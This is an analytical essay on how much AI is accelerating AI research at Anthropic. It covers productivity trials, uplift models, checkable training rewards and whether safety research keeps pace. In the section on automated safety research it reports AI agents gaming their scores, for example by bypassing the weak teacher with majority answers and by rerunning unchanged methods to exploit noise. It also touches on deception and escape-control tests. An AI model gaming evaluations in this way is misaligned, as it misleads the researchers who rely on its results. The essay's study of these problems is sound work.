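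By Anthropic's own measure, Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Neither figure measures a speedup. If the 26% refers to working time, and people spent no time on the work Claude led, they would finish the whole workload about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic.

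Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to get from code to research output in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, eight times the code then gives

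$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times the research output per person.

The uplift depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work. Coding might then take up only 17% of their time, so they would have to write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good replacement, they might spend 83% of their time on it and write it 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.91.

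The main weakness of this estimate is that a line of code may no longer be worth what it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. With that figure, the version of the model that Kwa considers more realistic, in which AI helps less with important code, gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, which would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast in the labour-and-compute model with fixed research compute.

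Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack emoji polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model in October helped them by a factor of about 12 on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the figure were a true labour uplift, the same model of AI progress would predict that overall progress had nearly tripled.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

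A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the earlier trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The real speedup was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks. One admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

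The tools in these trials are far behind the ones that Anthropic's staff now use, so the slowdown is no evidence about the effect of the tools used in late 2026. But the size of the error, about 40 percentage points among skilled people judging their own work, still applies.

Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers last spring and asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the phrasing. Building a dashboard ten times as fast adds little value if nobody needs it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and framing, and concluded that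 the survey provided little evidence about risk.

### What a doubling would imply

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she takes the doubling as given and calculates the labour uplift it would require. Software has to improve more than twice as fast, because training compute supplies part of the progress and has not sped up. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She treats labour and research compute as equally important, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas get harder to find, several months at the faster pace raise the required uplift further, to perhaps 10 times.

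The growth rates assumed earlier lead to much the same result. An uplift that starts at 5.3 and must grow sevenfold a year reaches about 10 after four months.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic could probably not have achieved this by hiring, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

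She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but such reports have been so unreliable that the agreement adds little. The inference is also only as reliable as the doubling it starts from, and raising a number to the power of 1/0.55, or squaring it, magnifies any error.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes a different step. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company multiplies research compute by *K* as well, progress rises by

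$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in this ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's help with labour and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. On this account, AI's share drops below half, though compute does not explain most of the speedup either.

METR's finding on training compute does not answer this, because research compute goes to experiments instead of final training runs. The interviews give Tadepalli some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of his post, quotes a researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

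His argument changes Cotra's calculation as well as the division of credit. The table shows the labour uplift that METR's 80% implies for several estimates of the overall speedup, at the moment progress speeds up and before ideas get harder to find.

| Overall pace | Pace if only AI's 80% counts | Labour uplift, research compute on its old trend | Labour uplift, research compute raised equally |
|---|---|---|---|
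| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 9.3 | 3.4 |

Doubling the pace with matching compute requires an uplift of 2.2, which is close to Kwa's figure of 2.5 from quite different data. Kwa's figure is only rough support, since it describes the spring and covers only coding.

But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from a record of what Anthropic did. He assumes that each additional chip costs about the same. If chips are scarce, or have to be taken from paying customers, the company would add fewer of them and AI would deserve more of the credit. By his numbers, as Barlark gives them, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its compute, which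 could settle the argument if the figures formed a series going back before October 2025 rather than a single snapshot.

The attribution also depends on what "due to AI" means. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips, and the full 80% is due to AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful for a regulator who wants to know what a limit on research compute would do.

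In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, since models are already better at the work and improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute.

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. In the formula with harder ideas, suppose β is 1, so each doubling of software efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. With compute fixed, each doubling then has to multiply effective labour by more than 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, for progress to speed up. If it multiplies labour by only 3, each doubling takes longer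 than the last, even though AI does all the work.

Davidson thinks that a moderate increase in capability has recently produced a large increase in labour, and this is the link he has revised most. He is less sure about the link from labour to total effort. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still appear later, particularly if much progress depends on methods that help only at larger scale. He thinks the final link, from effort to better models, is only a little stronger than he did before.

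His reasoning about the bottleneck assumes that labour has accelerated but compute has not, which Tadepalli denies. If Anthropic did give its researchers far more chips, then the doubling reflects labour and compute together, and is much weaker evidence of how far labour could go alone. The growth of research compute therefore matters as much to the forecast as to the division of credit. Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

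### How much comes from training on checkable tasks

No published figure isolates how much outcome-based training has improved the models, but the evidence above allows a rough bound.

AI first helped Anthropic mainly with engineering. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 counts only coding agents, and in the labour-and-compute model it raises the overall pace from 1 to about 1.44. If coding agents would have been useless without outcome-based training, that training would account for all of the extra 0.44, a little under half of the increase from 1 to 2 that METR estimates for October.

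Language models would still have been of some use for coding without outcome-based training. They wrote helpful code before developers trained them on test results at large scale, and better pretraining has improved them since. If we assume for illustration that outcome-based training supplied half of the coding uplift on a logarithmic scale, removing it would leave an uplift of about 1.6 and an overall pace of 1.19. The training would then account for the 0.25 difference in pace, or about a quarter of the doubling. Open training runs such as *Arctic-SWE* show large gains from this kind of training, but they start from small models, and the gains are in benchmark scores, not research output.

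Two things could push the true share above this range. Anthropic's agents have improved since the spring, and they now lead some research in addition to writing code. Training on test suites may also have taught them habits that help outside code, as the Surge AI experiments suggest. The share would be lower if much of the new code is of little use or if research compute contributed more.

A laboratory could measure the effect of reinforcement learning on code more directly, because it keeps copies of its models from before and after each stage of training. It could give some teams the copy from just before that stage and others the finished model, then compare what they achieve over several months with the same research compute. Researchers used to the better model would not want to spend months without it, an obstacle METR also met in its trials. A company competing with others would also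 lose the work that the teams with the older model didn't get done.

A cheaper test would run both copies on the same past research tasks, with no people involved. It would measure how much more an agent can finish alone after the training, but not how much faster a team using that agent improves the next model.

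## Whether AI research gains more than other capabilities

Outcome-based training could greatly speed up AI research and still do more for mathematics or ordinary programming. Whether AI research gains the most depends on how gains are measured.

| Meaning of "gains the most" | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Fastest improvement | How quickly the tasks that models can complete are getting longer or harder |
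| Highest level | How models compare with the best human experts |
| Largest share owed to checkable rewards | How much of the gain would disappear without outcome-based training |
| Largest effect on everything else | How much a gain in this capability speeds up progress in others |

A capability can rank high on one measure and low on another. Chess programs, for example, play far above human level, but improving them does not advance medicine.

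### What checking takes in each field

| Field | Grader | Time per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Comparison with a known answer | Under a second | A wrong argument can reach the right answer |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds for a short proof, much longer for a huge one | The formal statement may not match the intended theorem |
| Ordinary software | A test suite | Seconds to minutes | Tests reject some good repairs and accept some bad ones |
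| AI research | Training a model and measuring it | Minutes to weeks | Results are noisy and may not hold at larger scale |
| Forecasting | Comparison with what happened | Weeks to years, or under a second for past events | One outcome says little about a probability |

Mathematics has the best graders. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so one run settles whether the proof is valid. AI research rarely gets such a clear result. In the earlier example of seed noise, confirming a small drop in loss took 126 training runs. Those runs would take about seven GPU-hours at 196 seconds each, the average for competition scripts, and 1,260 GPU-hours at ten hours each.

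Forecasts are easy to check, but each check carries little information. Suppose that a certain type of event happens 60% of the time, and that one forecaster always predicts 60% while another predicts 70%. If the score is one minus the squared error, they average 0.76 and 0.75. The difference between their scores has a variance of 0.0096 per question, so showing that the better forecaster is better (with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm) takes

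$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0096}{0.01^2} \approx 750$$

independent questions. A developer can find that many among past events, provided that the model's training text ends before they happened.

Finding security vulnerabilities is also checkable, because an exploit either works or fails. Results in many other sciences are much harder to check than those in AI research. A researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that proving a new drug works can take months or years in the laboratory.

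Ryan Greenblatt argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 essay from Redwood Research, that quick checks help in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks that have them, and a trained agent can write its own tests and revise its work until it passes them, which lets it recover from most of its mistakes. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger.

Greenblatt finds that only some AI research qualifies. An agent can write a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, because it can check its results against a slow version known to be correct. It can also build well-specified internal tools, or improve prompts against a benchmark that runs quickly. Optimising a full-scale training run does not qualify, because checking the result takes expensive experiments and some optimisations change what the model learns. Greenblatt is unsure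 about building training environments, because it is hard to tell whether one is sound.

### Which field improves fastest

The broadest comparison of rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates time horizons from existing benchmarks. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed that the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold with each doubling of task length, as they do on its own tasks, and calculated the time horizon that would produce the published score.

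| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (a mock AIME) | 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months | 16 times |
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | 8 times |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Self-driving | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months | 1.5 times |

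AI performance was improving slightly faster on competition mathematics than on METR's own tasks, but METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy. The comparison also does not isolate progress in AI research, because METR's suite combines research engineering with ordinary software tasks.

The table also mostly leaves out fields without good graders, because they seldom have benchmarks. Progress is likely to be slowest in those fields, so the ones in the table are not typical.

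Time horizons can also grow at the same rate in two fields while ability improves more in one than in the other. The horizon for operating websites and desktop programs was only a minute or two, and Fithian found that 30-minute software tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. If the same is true of website and desktop tasks, their horizon could grow quickly with little improvement in ability. METR's current page on time horizons still reports similar exponential trends across fields, with very different absolute levels.

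By spring 2026, agentic coding may have moved ahead of mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index, but was on trend on Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics. However, a reader replied that the Epoch figure was only a conversion of Anthropic's data, in which case the contrast is not evidence about the relative progress of the two fields.

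AI forecasting has also improved very quickly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) described a comparison that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran using questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Wilson reports that the gap was 20 points in spring 2025. These scores use a different scale from METR's time horizons, so they cannot show whether forecasting improved faster than research engineering.

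### Where models stand against experts

Mathematics has the strongest results. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes.

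Benchmark scores in mathematics have risen just as far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reported that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

The published results in AI research are more modest. In October, agents completed only 35% of OpenAI researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5 as far from substituting for its researchers. The comparison favours mathematics, because a proof counts as a success even if it took thousands of failed attempts, whereas the OpenAI figure measures reliability on everyday requests. Even so, Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11% by refining an existing program, which is a much smaller achievement than either proof.

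AI agents are also better at ordinary software work than at AI research. Redwood Research's essay describes tests of both, using similar scaffolds and models from early 2026. On two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard but checkable AI research task, they made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress.

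The research task was harder because experts had already optimised what the agents were trying to improve, but the agents' weaknesses are still informative. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. They also wasted time waiting for runs to finish, a weakness that matters less when the check is a ten-second test.

Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while those on typical tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on the suite. By these estimates, horizons on easily checked software tasks were 40 to 60 times as long as on typical company work. These are one researcher's guesses, but Naam's later figures also imply a gap, and a larger one.

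### How much each field owes to checkable rewards

Outcome-based training probably accounts for a larger share of progress in mathematics and coding than in other areas. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and startups that build training environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. They trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. These two fields still have the most training tasks.

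Research judgement probably gains much less from training on code than engineering skill does. Greenblatt suspects that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, or through reinforcement learning in the specific field, and does not transfer well between fields. He estimates that pretraining advances a third to a half as fast as AI overall. If he is right, the judgement part of AI research advances at that slower pace.

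According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether improvements in reasoning will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, and most of the evidence comes from those two fields. Rapid progress in forecasting is consistent with broad generalisation, but developers may also have trained models on past forecasting questions, whose answers are easy to check.

Even the results of comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would depend on which tasks the developer chose for training. A company that trained heavily on machine learning experiments might find that checkable rewards improved the model's AI research skills more than its mathematics.

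### The effect on everything else

AI research has the strongest claim to gaining the most when gains are measured by their effect on other capabilities. A more efficient training method can improve the next model at almost everything, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not improve it.

Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure when research compute is fixed. If models would otherwise improve by ten points a year in each of ten fields, this speedup would add two points in each field, or 20 in total. If training directly on mathematics instead added five points in mathematics alone, the total gain would be a quarter as large. In this example, training for AI research would add more points than training on mathematics whenever it sped up overall progress by more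 than 5%.

Laboratories use the same coding agents for research that they sell to programmers, so training on ordinary software can produce much of this advantage without any tasks from AI research. In that case, training improves software engineering most, and that improvement has its largest consequences in AI research.

### What laboratories have reason to train

AI companies control nearly everything they need to train a research agent, including the code, the records of past experiments, the evaluation programs and the chips. Training agents on drug trials would require patients, regulatory approval and years of waiting, whereas an AI company can turn last week's experiment into a training task without involving anyone outside the company.

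They also have a strong commercial reason to do it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October stock-market filing as setting out a core business plan of "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The filing also shows how much computing Anthropic expects to need, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

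Spending on training environments is much smaller but growing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's estimate, puts Anthropic's actual purchases at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be only $450 million. The two figures may not conflict, because the investor's covers coding and computer-use environments from outside vendors, while the larger is an amount Anthropic reportedly discussed.

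Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. The environment company Mechanize estimated that training on each task uses about $2,400 of computing. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each would get 500,000 tasks and need another $1.2 billion of computing to train on them. At $200 each, it would get five million tasks and need $12 billion of computing. Buying a cheap but faulty task can therefore waste far more on computing than it saves on the price.

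These sums do not show that AI research gets the most attention. The interviewees named coding and office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as the main areas of growth. Customers pay for that work directly. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities, which gives laboratories a reason to buy fewer of them despite their excellent graders.

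Tasks from AI research may just be less visible. Laboratories build some environments themselves, both to keep their priorities secret and because their own staff are the experts in AI research. Public versions also exist. For example, the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments that include the NanoGPT speedrun.

Incentives can lead a laboratory to build more research environments and run more experiments in parallel, but they cannot make a ten-hour experiment finish sooner or make a small-scale result prove that a method works at scale. If mathematics and AI research received equal effort, mathematics would probably improve faster. It is unclear how far greater effort on AI research makes up for its worse graders.

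### Safety research with a score

Better research agents could help safety researchers as well as those who make models more capable. How much they help safety research depends on how many safety questions have a useful score.

| Safety question | Can a program score it? |
|---|---|
| Does a model state things it privately knows to be false when someone pressures it? | Yes, on existing benchmarks |
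| Does it obey instructions hidden in a document? | Yes, in simulated attacks |
| Would it deceive its developers in a situation nobody has thought of? | No, because nobody has built the test |
| Would a far more capable model stay under control if it had a real chance to escape? | Only by taking the risk |
| Do the available results justify releasing a model? | No, because the answer rests on human judgement of the whole argument |

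Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in April on a safety problem with an unusually clear score. A weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

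If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model reaches 75% when it could have reached 80% with ideal training, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not seen, and 0.47 on coding tasks.

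The experiment had the same problems as automated work on capabilities. Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the task. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

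In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

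The reward was designed to resist narrow improvements. It was the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero, however much it improved the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know about an additional benchmark used to test whether the improvement generalised. The top-scoring method improved the model on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

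Experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. A fairer test started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups performed about equally well, so agents may need little human judgement about where to start when a problem has a good scoring metric.

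The improvements may have weakened other capabilities. All ten winning methods lowered the small models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they tried, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. This put a method in the top three in only one case.

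Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised against this audit, so the score probably overstates how well its training would work elsewhere.

### Whether safety research keeps pace

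These experiments support the view that safety research and capabilities research will speed up together. Much of the work overlaps, since an agent that can design training data to improve mathematics can also design it to improve honesty. In early 2026, Greenblatt expected that agents would soon often complete many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research. Agents in the August study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a laboratory can try far more ideas.

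Anthropic suggests that this volume of attempts could make up for weak judgement. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong teaching methods would let developers train agents on research that nobody can score directly. That would make some of the hardest safety questions tractable, but the production test shows that these methods do not yet work reliably on large models.

The opposing view is that safety research will fall behind because less of it can be scored reliably. Anthropic describes alignment problems as often "fuzzier" than capabilities problems. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main difficulty in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa thought it unlikely that AI would replace human judgement on this within 18 months.

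*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the stronger claim that even if agents are not trying to sabotage the work, their research on hard-to-judge questions will contain systematic errors that people fail to notice. Correct results can also together lead to an overconfident conclusion. The outcome could be a persuasive assessment that a dangerous model is safe. The August experiment avoids much of this problem by using benchmarks, but that also makes it weak evidence about research without them.

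Some outcomes are also dangerous to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a possible shortage of tasks that give feedback safely. A laboratory whose new training method makes a model less capable loses time and computing but can try again, whereas it may not get a second attempt if a new method for controlling a powerful model fails in real use.

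Capabilities research has fuzzy questions too, such as which architecture to scale up, but researchers eventually learn the answers from a large training run or from what customers will pay for. Safety researchers may not learn theirs until a failure happens. Chen and colleagues add that serious failures may appear only during work that lasts days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

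Both views can be right. Suppose that 70% of capabilities research and 40% of safety research can be scored reliably, and that agents make only the scored part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research would become about 2.7 times as fast (1 / (0.3 + 0.07)) and safety research about 1.6 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). The percentages are illustrative, but any difference in the same direction would leave safety research further behind even as it sped up. To keep the two in step in this example, a laboratory would have to increase safety research by a further factor of 1.7. More agents alone could not achieve this, because the remaining work depends mostly on human judgement, which is already scarce.
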